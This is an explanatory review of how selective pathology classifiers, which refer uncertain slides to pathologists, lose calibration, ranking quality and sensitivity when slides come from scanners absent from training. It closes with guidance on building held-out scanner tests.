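# Tissue classifiers that abstain when slides come from a scanner absent from training

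## How a classifier abstains, and what a scanner adds to the image

Pathologists diagnose cancer by examining thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. Many laboratories now scan the glass slides, and software can read the scans to flag a lymph node that contains tumour, grade a prostate biopsy or predict a mutation from the look of the cells. Because such software makes mistakes, some designers let it withhold an answer when its confidence is low and send the slide to a pathologist. Software with this option is called a selective classifier, and sending the slide to a pathologist is called a referral. Referral protects patients only if the software's confidence is low when its answer is likely to be wrong. A change of scanner can make confidence a less reliable guide to errors, even if the patients and tissue stay the same.

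### From glass slide to prediction

Before a slide is scanned, laboratory staff dissect the specimen, preserve it chemically (fixation), embed it in a solid block and cut the block into very thin sections. They stain each section, most often with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns cell nuclei blue-purple and most other structures pink, and mount it on glass. The scanner moves the slide in tiny steps beneath a lens, photographs each field and stitches the pictures together. Scanners usually work at 20× or 40× magnification and take from several minutes to more than ten per slide, according to the review *Digital Pathology in Dermatology*. The resulting whole-slide image typically fills 1 to 20 gigabytes, as estimated in *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016), non-binding guidance from the FDA, the United States regulator of medical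 devices.

A slide file is too large for an ordinary neural network to process whole, so software cuts it into square tiles. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) takes 16,278 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels from each slide. At a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, each tile is 56 micrometres across, wide enough for a handful of cells side by side.

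A pathology foundation model, a large network pretrained on many slides, then converts each tile into a list of numbers, called its features. The two models used by Hou and Huang (2026) in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* produce 384 numbers per tile. A smaller model combines the features of all tiles into one prediction for the slide. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni and colleagues (2025) did this to predict whether a lung tumour carries a mutation in the gene EGFR. They combined the features using multiple-instance learning, which needs a label for the whole slide but none for individual tiles. The output is a probability, which a decision cut-off converts into "positive" or "negative".

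Some systems skip the foundation model and train one network from pixels to diagnosis. The protocol *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* plans to compare the two designs directly on prostate biopsies. In both designs, the scanner affects the image before any model processes it. *HERO* (2026) points out that if a foundation model's features contain traces of the scanner, every model built on those features inherits the traces.

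### What the scanner contributes

Colour is the most visible difference between scanners. It depends first on the lamp (halogen, xenon or LED), whose spectrum determines which wavelengths pass through the stain. A sensor behind colour filters records the light, and the manufacturer's software then sets the exposure and white balance and corrects the colours. Colour can also vary within one scanner, and the FDA asks manufacturers how much the lamp's intensity and spectrum change over a single slide, a working day and the life of the device.

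Converting images to a common colour standard does not remove all the colour differences between scanners. Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues (2022), in *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images*, describe MIDOG 2021, a competition they ran on finding dividing cells in breast cancer across scanners. They had colour profiles for the Leica and Aperio scanners and used them to convert those images to standard RGB, but significant colour differences remained. In the *Multi-Scanner Canine Cutaneous Squamous Cell Carcinoma Histopathology Dataset* (2023), which has 44 slide images per scanner, tissue looks redder on the Aperio CS2 and the NanoZoomer 210 and brighter on the Aperio GT450.

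Scanner optics also add differences that colour correction cannot remove. A lens with a high numerical aperture, which gathers light over a wide angle, resolves finer chromatin texture in the nucleus. It also has a shallower depth of field, the range of depths in sharp focus, so small focusing errors matter more, as *Pre-analytical reporting in AI-assisted cervical cytology* explains. Even scanners from the same manufacturer can differ. Aubreville and colleagues show breast tissue from two Hamamatsu models, the NanoZoomer XR and the S360, with visibly different depth of field.

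Magnification labels are a poor guide to resolution. In *Enhancing liver fibrosis measurement*, slides scanned at a nominal 20× have pixels of 0.4533, 0.4954 or 0.5000 micrometres, depending on the scanner. A nucleus 10 micrometres wide therefore spans 22 pixels at the smallest pixel size and 20 at the largest, a difference of about a fifth in area. The 3DHISTECH scanner in the MIDOG competition reaches 0.24 micrometres per pixel, also at 20×. Resampling images to a common pixel size corrects the scale but cannot restore detail that the optics didn't capture.

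The image is then compressed. *Learned Image Compression and Restoration for Digital Pathology* (2025) reports that most scanner vendors still use JPEG and some use JPEG2000, which uses a different mathematical transform. Lossy compression of either kind discards fine detail, and the amount discarded is often unrecorded. The liver researchers, for example, list the JPEG level as unknown for three of their four cohorts. *A Comprehensive Overview of Computational Nuclei Segmentation Methods in Digital Pathology* (2023) notes that operators also adjust scanners in ways that nobody has standardised. For testing purposes, a "scanner" is therefore a device together with its settings and software, so two laboratories with the same model may have different scanners.

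### Separating the scanner from the stain, the laboratory and the patient

Images from two hospitals can differ for many reasons unrelated to scanning. *Developing Robust AI Applications for Clinical Use* lists the organ and tumour type, fixation, section thickness and staining protocol. Patients differ too, and in ordinary multi-hospital data all these differences are mixed together. The data in *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images* come from three institutions, each of which used its own scanner model. The images differ in colour, optical density and noise, but a drop in accuracy at one institution could come from the scanner, the staining or the patients, and the data are not enough to determine which.

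Rescanning the same glass slides on a second scanner isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue, stain and patient stay the same. The public SCORPION dataset contains 48 slides scanned on five devices. PLISM combines each of 13 H&E staining protocols with each of seven scanners, which gives 91 images of the same block of tissue samples.

PLISM allows a rough comparison of the effects of scanner and stain. *Contrastive fine-tuning* includes a matching test in which software is given a tile from one image and must find the same location among 256 candidate tiles from another. With seven unmodified foundation models, the right tile came first in 75% to 98% of attempts when only the scanner changed, and in 56% to 83% when the stain changed. Aubreville and colleagues had presumed that the scanner was the stronger influence. The PLISM figures do not quite refute this, because a scanner comparison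 uses one physical section, whereas a stain comparison uses neighbouring sections that do not contain exactly the same cells, which alone makes matching harder.

Rescans do not test a classifier on new staining or sectioning, as Hou and Huang acknowledge. A rescan may also be blurry enough to hide a feature that a pathologist annotated on the original scan, so copying labels from one scan to the other is not always safe.

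### Answering or referring

A selective classifier has two parts. One is an ordinary classifier f, which assigns a label f(x) to each slide x. The other is an acceptance rule: compute a confidence score s(x), give the answer if s(x) is at least the threshold t, and otherwise refer the slide. The score is often just the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer. Two quantities describe the result on a set of slides:

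coverage = (slides with s(x) ≥ t) ÷ (all slides)

selective risk = (wrong answers among slides with s(x) ≥ t) ÷ (slides with s(x) ≥ t)

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 slides through a classifier. It classifies 800, getting 16 wrong, and refers the other 200 to a pathologist. Coverage is 800/1,000, or 80%, and selective risk is 16/800, or 2%. Whether abstaining lowered the error rate depends on how many of the 200 referred slides the classifier would have got wrong. If it would have got 44 wrong, its error rate without abstention would have been 60/1,000, or 6%, so the referrals removed most of the errors. If it would have got only 4 wrong, the rate would have been 2% anyway, and the pathologist read 200 extra slides with no gain in accuracy on the rest.

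Raising t lowers coverage. It usually lowers selective risk too, but only if the wrong answers tend to have low scores.

### When a referral is worth its cost

Where should the threshold lie? C. K. Chow gave the classical answer in work on character recognition that began in 1957. Let a referral cost a fixed amount c. Let ℓ(y, f(x)) be the cost of answering f(x) when the truth is y, with zero cost for a correct answer, and let p(y | x) be the true probability of y given the slide. The expected cost of answering is then

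r(x) = Σ p(y | x) · ℓ(y, f(x)), summed over the possible truths y.

Each slide carries an expected loss of r(x) if the software answers and c if it refers. Losses add up across slides and the choice on one slide does not affect any other, so the total is lowest when the software takes the smaller loss on each slide. Under this policy, known as Chow's rule, the software answers if r(x) < c, refers if r(x) > c, and may do either if they are equal. When it answers, the classifier should give the label with the lowest expected loss.

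When every error costs 1, r(x) is one minus the probability that the label given is correct. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works out the case of two classes and c = 0.2. The software answers "tumour" when the probability of tumour is above 0.8 and "no tumour" when it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between. At c = 0.5 or more it never needs to refer, because even a coin toss has an expected cost of only 0.5.

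Medical errors are rarely equally harmful, and this affects when a classifier should abstain. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a missed tumour, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral (invented figures). If the probability of a tumour is p, answering "no tumour" carries an average penalty of 10p, which is below 0.5 only if p is under 0.05. Answering "tumour" carries an average penalty of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 once p exceeds 0.5. The software should therefore refer every slide with a tumour probability between 5% and 50%. A single threshold on the probability of the predicted label cannot reproduce this range, because it is not symmetric around 50%.

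All of this assumes that p is correct. With c = 0.2 and equal error costs, a slide with a reported probability of 0.95 has an apparent expected cost of 0.05, so the software answers. If the true probability is 0.75, the expected cost is 0.25 and the slide should have gone to the pathologist. But p doesn't have to be exact. According to the 2020 analysis, it need only fall on the correct side of each boundary. For example, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision when the boundary is 0.8. The harmful errors are therefore those near a boundary. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is a little too strict in concluding that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

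The costs may be harder to estimate than the probabilities, because a missed cancer and ten minutes of a pathologist's time have no common unit. A laboratory can avoid estimating them by fixing the share of slides it can refer, say 20%, and minimizing selective risk at the resulting coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best policy is to answer the slides with the smallest r(x) until it reaches that coverage. If the software answered a riskier slide and referred a safer one, swapping them would lower the risk without changing coverage.

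This policy uses r(x) only to rank slides, so any score that gives the same ranking works, even if its values are meaningless as probabilities. The same is true for a laboratory that fixes a maximum selective risk and wants the highest coverage, although it then needs slides with known diagnoses to set the threshold.

### Ranking, calibration and the new scanner

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a model as perfectly calibrated if exactly 90% of its answers with confidence 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is separate from good ranking, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that assigns 0.9 to every slide and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose which slides to refer. Squaring every confidence score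 makes a well-calibrated model poorly calibrated without changing the order of the slides.

A new scanner can damage either calibration or ranking. Suppose it raises confidence on all slides without changing their order. Referring the 20% of slides with the lowest confidence still picks the same slides, but Chow's rule now answers too many. If blur instead pulls every confidence score to about 0.8 and accuracy happens to be 80%, the classifier still looks calibrated, but its scores no longer rank the slides.

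A scanner may shift the features of every slide by roughly the same amount. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) plots PLISM tile features by scanner and finds clouds of similar shape, separated by a nearly constant offset. If the slide-level model were linear, such an offset would add the same amount to the log-odds of tumour (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) on every slide. This can change which slide the software refers first. If slide A has a tumour probability of 73% and slide B has 12%, the software is 73% confident in "tumour" for A and 88% confident in "no tumour" for B, so it would refer A first. Adding 1.5 to both log-odds raises the tumour probability to 92% for A and 38% for B. The software is then only 62% confident in "no tumour" for B, so it would refer B first.

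A still has the higher tumour probability, so the AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks positive slides above negative ones, would not change. But the order of referral has reversed. A stable AUC reported for a new scanner can therefore look reassuring even when referral has changed. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* cites a study of identical slides scanned on different devices, in which AUC stayed largely stable while calibration shifted with the scanner.

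Real offsets are unlikely to be this uniform. *UWarp* (2025), which presents a method for aligning scans of the same slide, found that the size of the shift for a trained two-class model depends on the type of tissue and how much of the tile is empty background. Slides with different mixtures of tissue would then shift by different amounts, which could also change the order of their tumour probabilities.

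Rabanser and Papernot expect calibration and ranking to deteriorate together under most shifts. On Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node tiles whose test images come from a different hospital than the training images, they found that accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what an ideal ranking would achieve. Hospital, stain and scanner all change at once there, so the result shows that abstention can degrade on tissue images, but not which change is responsible. *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* (2023) reports that using a colour calibration slide in four laboratories to standardise the colours of 1,161 whole-slide images consistently improved the calibration of a prostate cancer system's predicted probabilities, so some of the error in those probabilities had evidently come from colour.

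## What a new scanner does to predictions, and what that can cost a patient

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) rescanned the same breast cancer slides on several devices and ran the same models on every scan (*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*). The models ranked patients about equally well on every device, but they often gave the same patient a different probability, and sometimes a different label, depending on the scanner.

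### The same breast tumours on five devices

The slides came from 384 patients diagnosed in 2015 at Södersjukhuset, a hospital in Stockholm. Thiringer and colleagues scanned one H&E slide per patient on each of five scanners: a Philips Ultra Fast Scanner, a Grundium Ocus20, a Grundium Ocus40 and two Hamamatsu NanoZoomer-XRs. The resulting dataset, CHIME Multiscanner, holds 1,920 whole-slide images. The two NanoZoomers act as a control, since predictions should hardly differ between machines of the same model.

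The team tested 14 feature extractors: 13 pathology foundation models and one older network trained on ordinary photographs. They trained small slide-level models on each extractor's features, using 825 breast cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with slides from more than 40 sites. Three of the five tasks were to predict from H&E alone whether a tumour carries the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) or HER2, proteins that guide the choice of drugs. The other two were to tell grade 1 from grade 3 and to sort tumours into all three grades, which describe how much a tumour differs from normal tissue. The team repeated the training ten times on different random splits of the data, so every extractor has 50 results per task.

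The scanner had little effect on AUC. The extractors with a modern transformer design had similar AUCs, with overlapping confidence intervals. The clearest exception was grading, where most extractors did worse on the Ocus20, the only device limited to 20× magnification.

Agreement between scanners varied much more. Thiringer and colleagues treated the five devices as five raters who each label every patient, and computed Fleiss' kappa:

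κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means that every patient gets the same label on all five scanners, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa ranged from about 0.4 for the foundation model Phikon-v2 on HER2 to 0.85 for CONCHv1.5 on ER.

In CHIME, 8.8% of patients are HER2-positive. If a model called that share positive, a kappa of 0.4 between two scanners would mean that more than half of its positive calls on one scanner would turn negative on the other. With two possible labels and a share q of all calls positive, the chance that a slide positive on one scanner is also positive on the other is q + κ(1 − q), which here is 0.088 + 0.4 × 0.912, or 45%. The scanners would still agree on about 90% of all slides, because most slides are negative on both, so percentage agreement would hide the problem. At a kappa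 of 0.85, at least 85% of positive calls would stay positive.

A model's predictions can be consistent across scanners and still be poor. The network trained on photographs was fairly consistent on HER2 despite a low AUC, probably because it gave nearly every patient the majority label. CONCH and CONCHv1.5, which were trained partly on captioned images, were the most consistent models on four of the five tasks but did not have the highest AUCs. Newer or larger models were not reliably more consistent than their predecessors.

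The differences begin in the features. For each slide from one scanner, the team found the slide with the most similar average features among the 384 from another scanner. Between the Ocus20 and the Philips, the two slides came from the same patient 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5 features, but only 25.8% of the time with Phikon-v2 features. Between the two NanoZoomers, all extractors matched patients almost perfectly.

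### Reading the paired plots

Thiringer and colleagues also plotted the probabilities for each pair of scanners. Each point is one slide, with its probability on one scanner on the horizontal axis and its probability on the other on the vertical axis. If the scanner made no difference, all points would lie on the diagonal. For each of the ten training runs, the team fitted 100 smooth trend curves, each to a random half of the slides, and averaged them.

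For most scanner pairs, the average curve deviates from the diagonal by an amount that depends on the extractor. In the example plots for grade 3, the two NanoZoomers give nearly identical probabilities, whereas a NanoZoomer and the Ocus20 do not. The deviation is larger for H0-mini than for CONCHv1.5. This is a little surprising, since H0-mini's developers designed it to be robust and it did well on several other comparisons.

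The paper calls these departures a calibration bias, but the curves can't establish one because they compare predictions with other predictions rather than with outcomes. Suppose 30% of patients have grade 3 tumours, and the images from one scanner are so poor that the model gives every patient a 30% probability of having one. Those predictions are calibrated, yet they form a flat line when plotted against varied predictions from another scanner.

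A milder version of this probably affects many real plots. If each scanner adds random error to the probabilities, slides with a very high probability on one scanner will tend to have a less extreme one on the other. The curve then tilts towards the horizontal, even though neither scanner is biased upwards or downwards. Swapping the axes would produce the same kind of tilt.

The average prediction gives firmer evidence. If a model is calibrated, its average predicted probability equals the share of patients who have the condition. That share doesn't depend on the scanner, because the patients are the same. If the average is 34% on one scanner and 26% on another, and the gap is too large to be chance, the model must be miscalibrated on at least one of them. We can tell this without knowing any diagnoses, but we can't tell which scanner's predictions are miscalibrated. By the same argument,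 a curve that lies entirely above the diagonal shows miscalibration on at least one scanner, while a curve that crosses the diagonal may not.

When a laboratory turns probabilities into labels, even a seemingly harmless shift in those probabilities can change the labels of slides near the decision cut-off.

### Some classifiers barely notice the scanner

Other paired data confirm that the effect exists outside breast cancer. Carloni and colleagues used five foundation models to predict EGFR mutations in 224 lung specimens, each scanned on six scanners. For each specimen, they divided the standard deviation of the log-odds across scanners by the absolute value of the mean. Averaged over specimens, this ratio ranged from 0.32 to 0.45. If a specimen's mean log-odds are 1, a probability of 73%, a ratio of 0.4 corresponds to a typical range of about 65% to 80%. The ratio becomes very large when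 the mean log-odds are close to zero, so a few specimens with probabilities near 50% may dominate the average. Still, changing the magnification on a single scanner gave a ratio of only 0.12 to 0.17.

*UWarp* compared five scanners on 50 breast slides, using a model that predicts whether chemotherapy will clear a tumour. Predictions differed less between scanners for whole slides than for single patches, presumably because some patch-level differences cancel out. Hou and Huang still found scanner-dependent features in two encoders, using the public slides from *SCORPION* (2025).

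But a change of scanner barely affects several systems. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* reports a test of software that looks for microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect, in colorectal cancer. When the same slides were scanned on two scanners, the AUC was 0.88 both times, and the scores had a correlation of 0.98 and a mean difference of 0.01. Scores from simpler models on the same slides had correlations of only 0.82 and 0.70, so the same change of scanner can affect one classifier much more than another.

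Results for prostate grading are similar. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compares three models on slides scanned on Hamamatsu, Leica and Grundium devices. Average agreement on grade ranged from 0.905 to 0.956, measured by a kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily. Most slides kept the same grade, and most of the rest moved by one step. *Generalisation of automatic tumour segmentation in histopathological whole-slide images* reports that tumour outlines overlapped the reference outlines by a mean of 82.9% on the worst of five scanners and 84.6% on the best.

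The effect of a new scanner therefore depends on the classifier, the task and the devices, so no single figure can describe it. A good result for one product does not mean that another will perform well.

### Larger losses, with more than the scanner changed

The largest drops come from studies without paired rescans. In *Deep Learning-Based Fixation Type Prediction for Quality Assurance in Digital Pathology*, Thaeter, Niedermair and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell ordinary sections, preserved in formalin and embedded in paraffin, from frozen sections, which laboratories prepare quickly during an operation. The classifier uses only the thumbnail image stored with each slide. The training slides came from Munich and were scanned on a Leica GT450 DX.

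| Test slides | Scanner | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich | Leica GT450 DX | 0.94 | 89% |
| TCGA | Leica AT2 | 0.88 | 81% |
| Augsburg | Philips UFS | 0.72 | 56% |
| Regensburg | 3DHISTECH P1000 | 0.72 | 50% |

The hospital changed along with the scanner in every external test, so differences in staining and tissue may account for some of the loss. The TCGA result favours the scanner as an explanation. Those slides also came from elsewhere, but their scanner was made by the same manufacturer as the training scanner, and performance held up fairly well. The classifier read thumbnails, an unusual input that scanner makers produce in different ways, so a classifier that reads full-resolution tiles might have lost less performance.

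The accuracies are lower than one would expect from the AUCs. An AUC of 0.72 means that the classifier correctly ranks a random pair of slides, one of each type, 72% of the time. Yet in Regensburg, where there were 101 slides of each type, its accuracy was only 50%, the same as guessing. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive calls that are right, was 0.66. On an evenly divided set, that accuracy and F1 occur together only when almost every slide gets the same label. The classifier could still partly separate the two types, but nearly all its scores had moved to one side of the cut-off.

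Thaeter and colleagues list TCGA's scanner as a Leica, and none of the CHIME devices is a Leica. If the TCGA breast slides were also scanned on Leica devices, all five CHIME devices were target scanners. Thiringer and colleagues would then have compared unfamiliar scanners only with each other, and the CHIME results would not show how much performance their models had already lost in moving from the source scanner.

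An older experiment did measure how much performance falls on a new scanner. In *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, Aubreville (2021) trained a standard object detector to find dividing cells in breast cancer, using images from one scanner at a time. The mean F1 was 0.683 on the scanner used for training and 0.359 on another. (The abstract gives 0.325 for the second figure, but the paper's table averages to 0.359.) The score also depended on the direction of the change, since a detector trained on the Hamamatsu XR scored 0.138 on the Aperio CS2, while one trained on the CS2 scored 0.390 on the XR.

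All the tissue came from one Dutch medical centre, which removes many differences between laboratories. But each scanner was used for a different group of 50 patients, and only ten images per scanner were left for testing. The detector also predates pathology foundation models. The result is therefore better evidence that changing scanners can ruin a detector's performance than of how much a current system would lose. Aubreville also found almost no correlation (0.039) between the detector's performance and how easily two scanners could be told apart from its internal features, so a visible difference between images is a poor predictor of harm.

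### A fixed cut-off on a new scanner

Laboratories act on labels, which depend on a cut-off chosen using earlier data. The following example uses invented figures to show how the labels can become wrong even though the AUC does not change.

A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 detects cancer in 270 of 300 patients who have it, a sensitivity of 90%. A new scanner then lowers the log-odds of cancer by 0.5 on every slide, so a probability of 0.62 becomes 0.50. If 30 of the detected cancers had probabilities between 0.50 and 0.62, they now fall below the cut-off. Sensitivity drops to 80%, and the number of missed cancers rises from 30 to 60. The AUC stays the same because the slides are still ranked in the same order by predicted probability.

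Overall accuracy may even improve. Suppose the laboratory also tests 2,700 people without cancer, and the shift reduces false alarms among them from 270 to 162. Total errors then fall from 300 to 222, and accuracy rises from 90% to 92.6%. A laboratory that monitored only accuracy and AUC would conclude that the new scanner was at least as good as the old one.

Abstention catches errors near the decision cut-off, but the same shift creates new ones at the edge of the referral range. Suppose the software refers every slide on which it is less than 70% confident, meaning a cancer probability between 0.30 and 0.70. A pathologist then sees all 30 newly missed cancers, because their probabilities are now between 0.38 and 0.50. But cancers that used to score between 0.30 and 0.41 now score below 0.30. The software used to refer these patients and now reports no cancer, with a stated confidence above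 70%.

*Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners* reports a much worse case than this example, from a prostate study. The researchers chose a cut-off on slides from the Karolinska University Hospital at which the system missed no more than one cancerous slide, a sensitivity of 98.5%. They then applied the same cut-off to slides from Stavanger, scanned on a different Hamamatsu model. The AUC there was an excellent 0.976, but sensitivity was only 51.8%, meaning the system missed nearly half of the cancerous slides.

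The researchers then repeated the experiment with colour-corrected images for both training and testing. Sensitivity in Stavanger rose to 90.4%, while the AUC rose only slightly, from 0.976 to 0.982. The two hospitals prepare their slides in different laboratories, so the scanner was not the only cause of the original drop. But the correction uses each scanner's colours, measured from a reference slide, and doesn't adjust for how a laboratory stains its tissue, so scanner colour must have caused much of the loss. These results call for some caution because the second author worked for FFEI, which makes the reference slide and produced the colour profiles.

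The review *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* recommends choosing cut-offs on development data and testing them unchanged on outside data. If the prostate researchers had picked a new cut-off for Stavanger, they would not have seen the fall in sensitivity. A laboratory has to notice the problem before it can reset a cut-off or recalibrate the probabilities for its own scanner.

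### What a wrong answer costs

The consequences depend on what the classifier is used for. In cancer detection, a missed tumour can go untreated until symptoms or a later biopsy reveal it. A false alarm takes up reading time and may lead to extra stains, and it can result in needless treatment if a pathologist accepts it.

The number of false alarms also depends on what proportion of a laboratory's slides are malignant. In *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, 109 of 150 prostate test slides were malignant, a far higher proportion than many laboratories see, and the researchers warn that a lower one could mean more benign slides to check. At a specificity of 90%, 1,000 slides with the study's mix would produce about 27 false alarms. If only 20% of the slides were malignant, there would be 80, and a scanner that reduced specificity to 80% would raise that to 160.

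In breast cancer, errors in receptor status can lead to the wrong drugs. A patient whose ER-positive tumour is labelled negative could miss hormone-blocking treatment. A false positive for HER2 could expose a patient to drugs that may harm the heart and are unlikely to help. Laboratories normally establish receptor status with antibody stains, so a wrong prediction from H&E would cause these harms only if someone relied on it instead of the stain, or used it to decide which tumours to stain.

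Scanners may also affect how antibody stains appear. HER2 scoring depends on how strongly a brown dye marks the cell membrane. According to *Automatic grading of HER2 immunohistochemical whole-slide images*, the Aperio GT450 DX recorded the brown most densely, saturating strongly positive areas, while the Aperio AT2 suppressed it. Software trained on GT450 DX scans could plausibly score AT2 scans too low. However, some of the difference between the scans may come from differences in staining between the institutions.

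Tumour grade influences how aggressively doctors treat. In breast cancer, the number of dividing cells is one component of the grade, so a detector that misses them tends to make tumours seem less dangerous. In prostate cancer, the colour-correction study measured agreement between its system and a pathologist at Karolinska, and found a kappa of 0.354 before correction and 0.738 after. Two pathologists typically reach 0.5 to 0.7. The Karolinska pathologist had also graded the training slides, so differences of opinion between pathologists can't explain the low figure.

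Researchers who found that prostate grades mostly changed by one step between scanners consider these changes less serious than larger ones. That is fair on average, but a one-step change can still affect treatment. Doctors often monitor grade group 1, the lowest, without treating it, and a move to group 2 can start a discussion about surgery or radiotherapy.

The link between a classifier's score and a patient's treatment is clearest in lung cancer. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, built EAGLE, which predicts EGFR mutations from H&E slides. In their proposed workflow, EAGLE is a selective classifier, and the samples it abstains on go to a rapid genetic test instead of a pathologist. In the most cautious version, scores below 0.004 count as negative, scores above 0.999 count as positive, and EAGLE abstains on the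 rest. With these limits, 25% of patients' samples would skip the rapid test, and with looser limits of 0.038 and 0.995, 43% would.

Campanella and colleagues rescanned slides on Philips, Aperio and Pramana devices, and the AUCs were 0.870, 0.877 and 0.884. On the 224 slides available from all three, the correlations between scores were 0.83, 0.83 and 0.94, which they regard as evidence of robustness. But a correlation gives little reassurance when the limits are this extreme. A mutated tumour with a score of 0.006, for example, would go to the rapid test. If a new scanner lowered its log-odds by 0.5, the score would fall to 0.0037 and the software would call it negative. That change of about 0.002 is too small to show in a correlation over the whole range from 0 to 1.

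The patient might then start chemotherapy or immunotherapy when a drug aimed at EGFR would have been the right first treatment. Full sequencing could correct the mistake, but it takes about two to three weeks, and up to a quarter of samples in the standard workflow have too little tissue left for it. The rapid test also misses some cases, with a sensitivity of 91.8% at the New York hospital where the team ran its trial.

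### Has a scanner change harmed anyone?

No published case appears to show that a change of scanner led tissue-classifying software to harm a patient. This is weak reassurance, because someone could attribute a missed cancer to the new scanner only by suspecting it and rescanning the slide on the old one, which a busy laboratory has little reason to do.

The closest documented case involves blood and a change of stain. In the College of American Pathologists' *Horror Stories in Pathology Informatics* (2026), a podcast about real incidents with identifying details altered, two pathologists describe a ten-month-old boy who came to hospital with a fever. His blood count showed no neutrophils, the white cells that fight bacteria, and too many eosinophils, a related type. Doctors gave him high-dose intravenous antibiotics, admitted him to the children's cancer ward and scheduled a bone marrow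 biopsy, but his count was normal the next morning.

After the manufacturer of the stain changed its formula, the image-analysis software mistook neutrophils for eosinophils. Laboratory staff had checked the new stain by eye and found nothing wrong, but nobody had tested whether the software still read the slides correctly. A technologist, who was supposed to review every result, noticed the misclassified cells but was called away to an urgent test before correcting the count. On returning, the technologist forgot about the correction and released the result with the neutrophil field empty, which the system allowed. The staff were used to reclassifying the occasional cell, and nobody questioned the software when about 40% of the cells needed it.

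## Building a test on scanners the model has not seen

Before patients depend on a classifier, a laboratory can check whether it fails on a new scanner by running the finished version on slides from that scanner and comparing its answers with known diagnoses. The result means little if the classifier was trained on images from that scanner, or if someone adjusted it after seeing the test slides.

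### Preparing the test

The developer first lists every scanner whose images went into training, including images without labels. In the MIDOG 2021 competition, Aubreville and colleagues gave participants 50 unlabelled breast cancer cases from an Aperio GT450, and several teams used these images to adapt their detectors. The GT450 was therefore a source scanner.

Foundation models make the list of training scanners harder to complete. *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology* (2026) tests classifiers on slides from a hospital absent from their training data, but the classifiers use features from Phikon, a foundation model pretrained elsewhere. Phikon may have been pretrained on slides from the same scanner, even though the hospital was held out when training the classifiers. If a foundation model's developer doesn't disclose the pretraining scanners, those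 scanners should be listed as "unknown", and the test can show only that the scanner was new to the classifier.

Next, the developer sets aside all images from one or more scanners and splits the cases by patient, so that both the scanner and the patient in each test image are absent from training. The split by patient is easy to get wrong when slides have been rescanned. If a tumour's Leica scan is in the training set and its Philips scan is in the test set, the model is tested on tissue it was trained on.

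The developer then uses only slides from the source scanners to train the network and to choose any colour correction, the decision cut-off, the confidence score and its threshold. The slides used to set the threshold should come from patients outside the training set, because networks tend to be overconfident on slides they were trained on. The developer opens the target data only after all these choices are final.

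Choosing a threshold after seeing the target data introduces the same kind of bias as reporting only the best of several training runs. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for testing models on unfamiliar data, reports ten runs of the same network on lymph-node tiles, with only the random seed changed. Accuracy at the test hospital averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. If such results follow a bell curve, someone who used the test data to pick the best of ten runs would report about 80% on average.

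Some developers plan to tune their software at each new laboratory. *Augmenting the Pathology Lab* (2019) describes a system for skin slides that its developers tuned on slides from each of three laboratories, then tested on slides from other patients at the same laboratories. This is a fair test of software that will be tuned locally, but it doesn't show how the software would perform on a scanner it hasn't been tuned for.

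### Paired rescans

Of the three common designs, only rescanning the same slides isolates the scanner's effect. It can also reveal a problem before anyone has collected diagnoses. A correct answer can become wrong only if the predicted label changes, so if 1% of predicted labels change between scanners, the error rate without abstention can rise by at most one percentage point. You still need diagnoses to tell whether the changes made the answers better or worse.

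Each of the 48 slides in *SCORPION* went through five scanners: a Leica Aperio AT2, a Leica Aperio GT450, a Roche Ventana DP200, a 3DHISTECH P1000 and a Philips UFS B300. The team cut ten regions, each 0.8 millimetres across, from every slide, which gives 2,400 images across the five scanners. When they plotted the images' colour statistics without matching images of the same tissue, the scanners overlapped so much that they seemed alike. Subtracting the AT2 values for the same tissue separated most of the scanners clearly.

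The team also proposed scoring consistency by measuring agreement for each of the ten pairs of scanners and reporting both the average and the worst. It trained a network on images from the AT2 and the P1000 to outline cancer. The outlines from two scanners had an average Dice score, a measure of overlap, of 84.9% (identical outlines score 100%), but the worst pair scored only 75.6%. Only six of the ten pairs compare a source scanner with a target scanner. A laboratory replacing its scanner needs the result for its own pair, so even the worst pair's score may be the wrong one to use.

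The published description of SCORPION lists no diagnoses, so researchers can use the dataset to measure agreement but not errors. High agreement can also be misleading, as it was for the network trained on photographs. When the SCORPION team trained networks with a penalty for inconsistent predictions, too large a penalty made the networks worse at outlining cancer. The team attributes this to the networks giving trivial but consistent answers.

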